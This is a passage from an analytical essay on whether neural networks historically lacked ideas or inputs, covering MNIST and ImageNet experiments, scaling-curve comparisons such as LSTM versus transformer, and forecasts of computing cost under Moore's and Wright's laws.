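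Both men knew the rival method at first hand, and few people can have had better evidence on how the two approaches compared. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls a stimulating and competitive group under Jackel that included Vapnik and LeCun. In the year of the bet, Le Cun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues (1995), in *Learning Algorithms For Classification*, compared methods for recognising handwritten digits.

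Jackel and Vapnik bet on whether a theory would turn up and whether the networks would stay useful. Neither wager was about faster computers or more labelled pictures, which Hinton says were the real limit. Bets have to be short, so these don't prove that nobody at Bell Labs was thinking about hardware, but they do show two well-informed people treating the future of neural networks mainly as a question of theory. Their side-by-side comparisons could show which method was better with the inputs of 1995, but not how either would perform with a thousand times as much.

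### Adding compute and little else

Video games made that experiment affordable. Nvidia had sold GPUs since 1999. Until 2007, Cireşan and colleagues explain, people who wanted to use them for anything other than graphics had to rewrite the problem as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let people program the chips in something close to an ordinary programming language. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Understanding AI reports that investors disliked the expense and that Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008.

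Hinton heard about the chips from a former student around 2006. At a conference in 2009 he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy them, because the chips would make their programs run about thirty times as fast. He then wrote to Nvidia to ask for a free one, and the company declined.

Researchers had found that plain neural networks with many layers seemed no better than shallow ones. Cireşan and colleagues used a GPU to investigate whether such networks do not work at all or "just need more training time," which is almost exactly the question of whether an approach lacks an idea or inputs. Nobody had settled this before because the experiment was nearly impossible on ordinary processors. Splitting the work over a cluster of computers did not help, because the machines lost too much time passing messages to one another.

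Their test material was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They used plain backpropagation and ordinary layered networks, and varied the size:

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Hours of training on the GPU | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 41 |
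| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 44 |

The best earlier methods, both more complicated, had made 39 and 40 errors. A margin of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence that the plain method beat them. But the plain method, which most of the field had dismissed, at least matched the best of the elaborate ones, and it did so by using bigger networks and training them for longer. Among the first four networks, errors fell each time the number of weights went up.

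The experiment also worked without some of the newer ideas. By Hinton's account, researchers had made several technical advances between 2005 and 2009. One was *pre-training*, in which a network first learns to reproduce its data without any labels so that it starts from sensible weights. Cireşan and colleagues started from small random numbers instead. They also used an S-shaped non-linearity, of the kind LeCun had used in 1998, rather than rectified linear units. (Its slope peaks at about 1.14, so it weakens the error signal much less than a curve whose slope never exceeds one quarter.) At least for reading digits, a large amount of compute made pre-training and rectified units unnecessary, so neither was strictly a missing idea.

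One idea that did matter was distorting the training images. Before every pass through them, the program rotated, stretched and wobbled each one slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues think this is why a network with 12 million weights could learn from 60,000 images without simply memorising them. The wobbling imitates the small uncontrolled movements of a hand, and the program turned 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. The researchers were therefore using cheap compute to turn some knowledge of handwriting into labelled data, which makes the result a slightly impure test of whether neural networks had lacked inputs or an idea. It also limits how far the result generalises, because bending an image of a 7 can produce another believable 7 but bending a photograph of one dog can't produce a photograph of another breed.

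A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that several such networks working together got better results than all previously published methods. The researchers gave each network a differently prepared version of the images to allow for differences in the slant and width of handwriting.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that advances in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms, although they expected the most successful future methods to combine both.

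### Adding labelled data as well

Somebody had to collect the photographs for training, and Fei-Fei Li set out to do it. She had already built a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and had noticed that vision programs did better when trained on larger and more varied sets. She gave little thought to neural networks. She based her target on an estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", and when she presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, it was in a poster session.

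To get people to use ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li started a yearly contest with about 1.4 million of its pictures in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. Li began to wonder whether the data set was too much for existing programs. More labelled data had done little to improve the methods most people were using.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network got 15.3 per cent of the test pictures wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. A picture counted as wrong if the right label was not among an entry's five best guesses. The network ran on two GPUs, which Hinton says Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom.

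It would be convenient if this were a clean demonstration that the inputs had been lacking, but the team changed several other things too:

- The network used rectified linear units in place of the S-shaped kind.
- It used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't lean too heavily on any one of them. Hinton says this improved the result by about one percentage point.
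- The program trained on large patches cut from different positions in each picture, which gave it more examples and taught it that an object's exact position doesn't matter.
- Krizhevsky wrote unusually fast code for *convolution*, LeCun's method of applying the same small detector at every position in a picture. Convolution itself was an old idea.

The lead over the next entry was almost 11 points. If Hinton's memory is right, dropout accounts for about one of them. We can't tell from the contest result alone how much of the rest came from new ideas, old ideas, more data or more compute. But the result does rule out the view that networks of this type could never handle real photographs. Computer-vision researchers had expressed that view when LeCun's networks read digits, and they did not regard reading digits as real vision.

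Comparing vision with speech recognition gives a rough check on which input vision lacked. American defence funding had already paid for large collections of labelled speech, with millions of examples. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used GPUs to train a network that did slightly better than the best existing system at identifying the sounds in speech. Vision followed three years later, once it had labelled pictures as well. We would expect this order if both fields needed compute and only vision still lacked data. But the comparison is loose. Hinton thinks speech is easier than vision, the 2009 network relied on pre-training, and he describes the database in that first experiment as small.

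Suitable chips and the ImageNet data were both available by 2009, but about three years passed before anyone combined them successfully. LeCun saw that a neural network could win Li's contest, but all the students and postdocs he approached in his laboratory declined to work on it. Hinton was also reluctant until Sutskever insisted. Someone who checked on neural networks in 2011 and found the contest full of support vector machines could have concluded that the data hadn't helped.

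### Separating ideas from data in a 1989 network

In a more controlled experiment in 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes, then tested the effects of modern ideas and more data separately. The original network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training it took three days on a workstation, but only about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, which was some 3,000 times as fast.

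The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by randomly picking the same number of MNIST digits and shrinking them to the old size. The 1989 network made 102 errors on its 2,007 test images, and his copy made 82. The results match only roughly, partly because the images differ and partly because the old paper leaves out some details.

He then brought in later ideas a few at a time:

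1. A different way of measuring error during training left 87 mistakes, slightly more than before.
2. A newer rule for deciding how far to move each weight reduced them to 72.
3. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, with 60 passes through the data instead of 23, reduced them to 43.
4. Dropout and rectified linear units, with 80 passes, reduced them to 32.

He also went back to the copy of the 1989 network and gave it nearly seven times as many images, with no new ideas. Finally he combined the two. The errors on 2,007 test images came out as follows:

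| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern ideas | 32 | 24 |

The modern ideas removed 50 errors without new data, and the extra data removed 28 without new ideas, but these gains overlap. With the modern ideas in place, the extra images removed only eight more errors, few enough to be partly chance. The biggest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images, which is an easy way to make more training examples from existing ones. More than half of the improvement listed under ideas in the table therefore came from a substitute for data.

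The ideas also needed more compute. Making 80 passes instead of 23 takes almost four times as long, so one training run on the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three. A researcher could have tolerated one such run, but finding out which changes help takes many. Karpathy could see the result of a change after a few minutes, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have waited a week or two. Some ideas were probably missing in 1989 because researchers lacked the compute to find them.

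None of these ideas was indispensable, since the network worked before Karpathy added any of them. For reading digits in 1989, either more data or better ideas would have helped, and each could partly substitute for the other, so "short of inputs" and "missing an idea" were not entirely separate diagnoses.

Results from a network this small are much weaker evidence on the larger question. The network that won in 2012 had about 6,000 times as many weights. Karpathy kept the network at its original size throughout, so he never tested what a bigger one would do, and a network with fewer than 10,000 weights can learn only a limited amount from extra data. His program ran more slowly on a powerful GPU than on the laptop because there was too little work to divide up. His experiment also left out several important later inventions, because they only begin to matter in much larger networks. Karpathy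 ran out of easy improvements and thought that further gains would have to come from a larger network. He also thought that someone sent back to 1989 would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer.

The 2010 digit experiments suggest he was right. Cireşan and colleagues used old ideas and a network more than a thousand times the size of Karpathy's, and their error rate was 0.35 per cent. Karpathy's best version, with modern ideas and 50,000 images, had an error rate of about 1.2 per cent. Cireşan's team used sharper images and a different test set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

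A researcher in 1989 could have approximated the data half of Karpathy's experiment without new data by training the network on a quarter of the images, then on half, then on all of them. If the errors were still falling when the images ran out, more images would probably have helped. If they had stopped falling long before, labelled data was not what limited that network. The same test works for any input that a researcher can restrict.

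### Waiting for different things in turn

All of this concerns neural networks after 1986. Before backpropagation became widely known, they lacked an idea, a practical way to train hidden layers. Understanding AI explains that this was hard because changing one weight in the middle of a deep network could affect the output in complex and unpredictable ways. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a rigorous and correct analysis of what single-layer networks can't do. Hinton says that they also strongly implied that adding layers and finding better training methods would not help. That implication was wrong, but the mistake made little practical difference for about the next fifteen years.

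McCarthy's scepticism was therefore reasonable in 1976, when researchers had no way to train neural networks. Ten years later they had one, and from then on compute and labelled data mattered most. By 1990, the lack of a training method was no longer a good reason to reject neural networks. A judgement that an approach is missing an idea needs rechecking whenever someone publishes a candidate for it.

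Neural networks still needed new ideas after 2012. Hinton told Mitchell that people had to invent things like the *transformer*, the network design behind current language models, to make the method "really efficient". Such an idea has much the same effect as a cheaper chip, because it gets more out of each operation.

Even after the ImageNet victory, it was hard to tell what neural networks needed next. In 2017 Hinton told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that researchers should dispense with it and find a new path, according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*. The language models that followed still learned by backpropagation, but with far more text and compute.

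## Measuring whether an approach gains more than its rivals

Knowing that an approach lacks compute isn't enough reason to back it, because cheaper computing helps its rivals too. If the leading approach improves just as fast, the weaker one will stay behind however cheap computing becomes. Choosing between them requires comparing how steeply each improves as compute grows, which today's results alone don't show.

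Researchers describe the steepness with a *scaling curve*, the measured relation between the amount of an input and performance. For many learning systems the curve is close to a simple formula:

error = A × C^(−a)

C is the amount of compute, and A is the error when C equals 1. The *scaling exponent*, a, measures how steeply the error falls as compute increases. With an exponent of 0.07, every doubling of compute lowers the error by about 4.7 per cent of its current value.

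### Two curves that cross: an invented example

Take two imaginary approaches to the same task, and let C be compute relative to today, so that C is now 1. The leader's error is 0.30 × C^(−0.02) and the challenger's is 0.60 × C^(−0.07). The challenger makes twice as many mistakes today, but its curve is steeper:

| Compute relative to today | Leader's error | Challenger's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
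| 1,000 | 26% | 37% |
| 2^20, or about 1 million | 23% | 23% |
| 2^30, or about 1 billion | 20% | 14% |

Setting the two formulas equal gives C^0.05 = 2, so the curves meet at C = 2^20, or after 20 doublings. In general, the number of doublings until two such curves meet is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of today's errors, divided by the difference between the exponents. Here that is log₂(2) / 0.05 = 20. Anyone who compared the two approaches after ten doublings would still find the leader well ahead and might reasonably give up on the challenger.

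The forecast is very sensitive to the measured slopes. If the challenger's exponent is really 0.06, the difference shrinks to 0.04 and the curves meet after 25 doublings, at about 34 million times today's compute. An error of 0.01 in one exponent therefore raises the compute required 32-fold. An error in the other direction matters less, because with an exponent of 0.08 the curves meet after about 17 doublings.

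Mistakes of that size are easy to make. Researchers can't run the challenger on compute that doesn't exist yet, so they have to measure its slope by running it on less compute than they have. On a tenth of today's compute, its error would be 70.5 per cent if the exponent is 0.07 and 68.9 per cent if it is 0.06. In a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts the measured error by about 1.5 points, so this comparison could hardly distinguish the two exponents. A longer test would help. A wider range of compute would too, because on a hundredth of today's compute the two predictions are almost four points apart.

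### Toy problems and learning curves

*One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) describes Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky's worry that the revival of neural networks rested on "toy-sized problems", with no theoretical analysis to show that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size. Papert's main example is a network that learned to switch on for either of two signals but not for both, a task a single unit cannot do. The network needed 2,232 training steps to learn the right answers to only four inputs.

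Papert had reason to expect worse on larger tasks. Learning to respond to only one of the two cases would have been much easier for the network. He and Minsky had proved that learning several tasks together can be harder for a single-layer network than learning them separately, by an arbitrarily large factor. If networks with hidden layers behaved the same way, realistic problems could use up any amount of extra compute.

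He was right that results on a problem with four possible inputs are weak evidence about realistic problems. But he also wrote that networks "scale very badly", although he had no measurements of this for networks with hidden layers on a realistic task. The proofs covered a simpler kind of network. He also noted that the new demonstrations could easily have run on the computers of 1970, and concluded that the revival was mostly cultural. That is evidence against better computers as the explanation, but not against the other obvious explanation, that researchers now had a way to train hidden layers.

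Five years later, *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs, gave a way to measure part of what Papert wanted to know without waiting for a theory. They wanted to avoid spending weeks training a program on a full set of data only to find that it was poor. Training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best is faster, but it can pick the wrong program. In their example of three hypothetical programs, the one that does best on 10,000 examples falls behind once there are more than 15,000.

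Their method uses two errors, the one on examples the program has trained on and the one on new examples. With more data, the first usually rises and the second falls, until they meet at a common floor. They assumed that with n training examples the test error is a + b/n^α and the training error is a − b/n^α, where a is the floor. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Train the program on several modest amounts of data and record both errors each time.
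2. Add the two errors. The b terms cancel, which leaves twice the floor.
3. Subtract one from the other. The difference is 2b/n^α, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its slope gives α and its height gives b.
4. Put the three numbers back into the formula to predict the test error on the full data.

They tried this on a new version of LeCun's digit-reading network that had more feature detectors. Training it on all 60,000 digits would take three weeks. They predicted from three smaller runs that its error after full training would be less than half the old network's. They then did the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

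The floor matters as much as the slope. In the invented example, both errors fall forever, but a real approach's error may level off while it is still too high. More data will never get a network of fixed size below its floor, so a high floor is a sign that the network needs something other than more data. Cortes and colleagues also found that harder tasks had both a higher floor and a smaller exponent. A slope measured on an easy problem is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a hard one, which partly supports Papert's worry.

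Their forecast extended to only about five times the amount of data at which the new network's advantage had become obvious, whereas the challenger in the invented example needs a millionfold increase. They also varied only the data, so their curves could not be used to predict how a network a thousand times larger would perform, and size later made the difference.

### Chess, weather and oil wells

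Records from several decades cover a much wider range of compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected them for five fields and fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of the computing power behind it:

| Field | Improvement that went with ten times the compute | Variation in performance that compute explains | Data points |
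|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Ratings in chess and Go use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 per cent against them. In all five fields, each equal improvement required multiplying compute by the same factor. In chess, for example, if there are ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A steady rise in playing strength therefore needs exponential growth in compute.

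Some of these figures are much firmer than others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the compute for only five. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100 per cent, leaving only BP. The BP estimate depends on separating two large trends that nearly cancel. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would add more than 200 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100 per cent. The estimate is possible only because the fit also subtracts 14 points a year as the easier oil runs out.

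More generally, a fit that includes only compute also attributes to compute the effects of whatever else improved over the same decades, including software. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the software changes needed to use the extra compute. To show that compute causes improvement, they point to experiments within the fields. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a calculation for twice as long as usual and see whether the forecast gets better.

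They also cite a study of chess programs, which found that a modern program running on one ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Another study found that old programs play much better on modern machines. Both hardware and software clearly matter a great deal in chess, so it would be a mistake to read the 88 per cent as the share of progress due to compute alone.

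These results are good evidence that whole fields respond to compute, but they are much less help in choosing an approach within a field, because each line combines all the approaches people used. Go programs, for example, improved a lot after 2006, when researchers adopted a search method that samples possible continuations of the game. The average slope for Go in 2000 would have given no reason to expect that method to win.

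### An advantage that grows with compute

Comparing two approaches properly requires training both on the same data with varying amounts of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older network that reads text in order and carries forward a running memory of it. The transformer, which began to replace it in 2017, can look back directly at any earlier word in the passage.

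The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the non-linearity or the rule for adjusting the weights. For each version, they measured how much compute it needed to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, including the switch from the LSTM, they would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold.

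They then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. Before fitting the curves, they subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for the part of text that no model can predict. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. A transformer without several later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so switching designs changed the slope much more than those refinements did.

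As a result, the transformer's advantage grows as the target loss falls. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If the fitted curves also held for much smaller models, they would cross at around 10 trillion operations, and the LSTM would be the better design below that. This crossing point is a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute in the fit.

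This makes it harder to separate inputs from ideas. The transformer is an idea, and it needs no special chip or data. But how much it helps depends on how much compute its users have, so part of what looks like progress in methods comes from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example, a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. The methods seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

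The transformer is also not a missing idea in the strict sense, since an LSTM with enough compute could reach the same loss, at least if its loss keeps falling as compute grows. But the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute, so the amount required soon becomes absurd. A shortage of compute can also hide an existing good idea. A design that improves faster with scale may look only slightly better on small models, or even worse, so a researcher with a small budget would have little reason to persist with it.

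Extrapolating from small models is risky, however. Training a typical notable AI model in 2023 took about a million times the smallest amount of compute in the fit. Extending the curves that far implies that all the changes together made training 3,360 times more efficient, with the switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributing a factor of 352. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the measured loss at the small end fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

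Poor training of one of the designs is a larger risk than random error in the fits, because the exponents have margins of at most 0.001. Researchers spent years learning how best to train transformers at different sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Similarly, people had long thought an older rule for adjusting weights was unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study got it to work almost as well as the usual one. Any neglected approach is likely to have this problem, because few people have worked on getting the best out of it, so its measured slope may be too low.

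### The bitter lesson as a claim about slopes

Often nobody has measured the slopes, but Sutton's "bitter lesson" can serve as a rule for guessing them. In terms of the curves, he claims that building human knowledge into a system lowers its error today but makes its curve flatter. He argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use, and that encoding it takes researchers' time away from methods that scale.

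Sutton illustrates this pattern with speech recognition. In a competition funded by the American defence department in the 1970s, some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The winning teams used statistical methods with less built-in knowledge of speech and far more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should give machines only the methods for making discoveries, mainly search and learning.

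Soon after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successes of neural networks contain plenty of human design. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it is in a picture. Sutton partly concedes the point in the essay, where he writes that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". So an approach can have some built-in knowledge and still improve steeply with more computing power. The chess program that could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 computer also complicates Sutton's argument, because it shows that better software could have replaced much of the hardware.

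Sutton also chose his four fields after the winners were known. His examples show that methods that need a lot of computation can win, but not how often such methods lose.

I think the rule's main weakness in practice is that it is too coarse. Someone following it in 2017 would rightly have preferred a network that learns from text over a hand-written grammar. But the LSTM and the transformer are both general methods that learn from data, so the rule gives no reason to choose between them. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues do provide a reason, and they needed only eight GPUs for three days.

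### Whether language models lack scale or ideas

The same question has since come up about language models. Ilya Sutskever, who had once pressed a doubtful Hinton to build bigger networks, argued in November 2025 that the field needed new ideas again. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The text available for *pre-training*, the first stage of training on huge amounts of writing, is finite. More fundamentally, he thought models generalise "dramatically worse than people", who need far fewer examples to learn something and then make fewer strange mistakes.

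He clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025), though people easily mistook his view for a prediction that progress would stop. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute his view, but it doesn't confirm it either, because developers changed their methods and data while they added compute. Thompson and colleagues had the same difficulty with chess.

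Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a more talented student practises for 100 hours and has the better career. He suspected that developers, perhaps unintentionally, choose training tasks that resemble the published tests. If so, scores on those tests will rise more steeply with compute than the abilities people care about, and a scaling curve based on those scores will make the approach look better than it is.

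He also thought that researchers no longer need the largest computers to show that an idea works. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimated was equivalent to about two of today's GPUs.

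Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous straight away, and that people came to rely on it because it kept working with more and more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others, since it had raised $3 billion and larger rivals had to spend much of their money on serving customers. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Sutskever runs a company with less compute than its main competitors, and those competitors have an interest in believing that scale is decisive.

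The LSTM experiments, which Gundlach and colleagues revised in 2026, partly support both Sutskever and Patel. The transformer's steeper slope appears in models that a small laboratory can afford to train, so Sutskever is right that researchers need not wait for the largest computers to test a good idea. But the size of the transformer's eventual advantage remains uncertain by a factor of more than seventy, and only larger runs can narrow that range, as Patel said.

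Data may matter more than either of them allowed in that exchange. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes of data set, and they note that newer collections of text could have a larger effect than the roughly threefold differences they found among most older ones. They cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and J. Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data".

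## Forecasting the input and deciding when to start

In the invented example of two crossing curves, the weaker approach overtook its rival after 20 doublings of compute. Whether that is worth waiting for depends on how long 20 doublings take. The base-2 logarithm of the required multiple gives the number of doublings, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which take 30 years if the input doubles every 18 months, 20 years if it doubles every year and 10 years if it doubles every six months.

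All three rates describe computing, but they measure different things. Eighteen months is the popular version of Moore's law, and one year is Moravec's figure for the late 1990s. Six months is roughly how often the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled since 2010, according to *Data on AI Models* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Choosing the wrong rate can move the date by twenty years.

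### Cheaper inputs and larger budgets

The six-month rate is the easiest to misuse, because most of that growth came from increased spending. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49 per cent a year. Together, these two increases roughly account for the growth in compute, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2.

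The compute available to an approach that nobody funds grows by only 49 per cent a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 34 years, compared with less than nine at the headline rate of fivefold a year. Someone who applied the headline rate to a neglected approach would expect that increase about 25 years too early.

Computing power per dollar can grow more slowly than chip performance, because better chips may also cost more. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits this growth into 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, grew by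 62 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025. Launch prices rose by about 15 per cent a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41 per cent a year.

A small group can make up for some of this with money. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the price of compute as roughly constant for small buyers but sharply rising for the world as a whole, because chip factories take time to expand. A grant that multiplies a small group's computing budget by ten therefore gives it about ten times the compute now, instead of in nearly six years. The largest developers can't keep multiplying their budgets, because a $1 billion training run would cost $1 trillion after five and a half years if the cost grew 3.5-fold a year.

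### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, *Moore's law* holds that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

Here t is time, A is the cost at the start and m is the rate of improvement. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, makes cost depend on how much people have produced:

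cost = B × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, the total number of units anyone has made so far. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x lowers the cost by about 20 per cent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

The two laws give the same forecast while production grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 20 per cent every two years, and so does Moore's law with a suitable m. The forecasts differ once production stops growing. Suppose an industry has made 100 million units and goes on making 50 million a year. Its next three doublings take two, four and eight years. Wright's law then predicts slower and slower improvement, while Moore's law still predicts a 20 per cent fall every two years.

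Under Moore's law the input gets cheaper whatever anybody does, but under Wright's law it gets cheaper only while somebody keeps buying it. If Wright's law holds, neural-network researchers can wait for cheaper graphics chips as long as people keep buying them for video games, but waiting doesn't work if every customer does it.

### How well such trends have predicted costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several variants on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of records. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data from before a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened afterward. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The test could not distinguish well between the two because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially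 in almost every case and annual production seldom fell much.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

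Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained how such errors build up. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever that leaves it. A bad year therefore sets the technology back permanently. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

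τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from mismeasuring the trend. More historical data shrinks only the second. In a test of more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. They were larger than the simple version of the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

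Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Their corrected formula and hardware figures imply that, with 18 years of past data, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by about two and a half years' worth of progress for transistors and four and a half for computer memory. At twenty years, the typical errors are about four years for transistors and seven for memory. Such forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish an input that will arrive in 15 years from one that will take 60, but not to choose the year to open a laboratory.

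These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to check. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The results therefore apply to inputs that keep improving, and anyone assessing a neglected approach has to decide first whether its input will.

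### Chips, training runs and text in 2026

The estimate that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year is based on only 12 quarters of sales. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at 36 to 66 per cent, which would make a millionfold increase take from 27 to 45 years. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, so anyone who checked then might have thought the trend was over. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

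GPU rental prices rose in 2026, against the trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in the price of renting an H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, after demand for AI models surged. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud company Nebius announced in September that it would raise its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. These increases hurt a two-year project, but a 40 per cent rise undoes only about ten months of improvement at the trend rate. They would matter for a twenty-year forecast only if the shortage lasted.

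Some of the past gains will be hard to repeat. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit arithmetic and special circuits for multiplying matrices raised the speed of Nvidia's chips about tenfold. Chip makers have since moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but few bits are left to remove.

The trend also favours programs that resemble neural networks. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, improves per dollar by at most about 8 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles every nine years, so a millionfold gain would take more than 180 years for an approach that spends its time fetching data rather than calculating. Nvidia's best chips have become slower since 2022 at 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific computing needs, because the company gives the space to low-precision circuits instead. This is another case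 of Hooker's hardware lottery, so a forecast has to be based on the kind of computing the approach needs.

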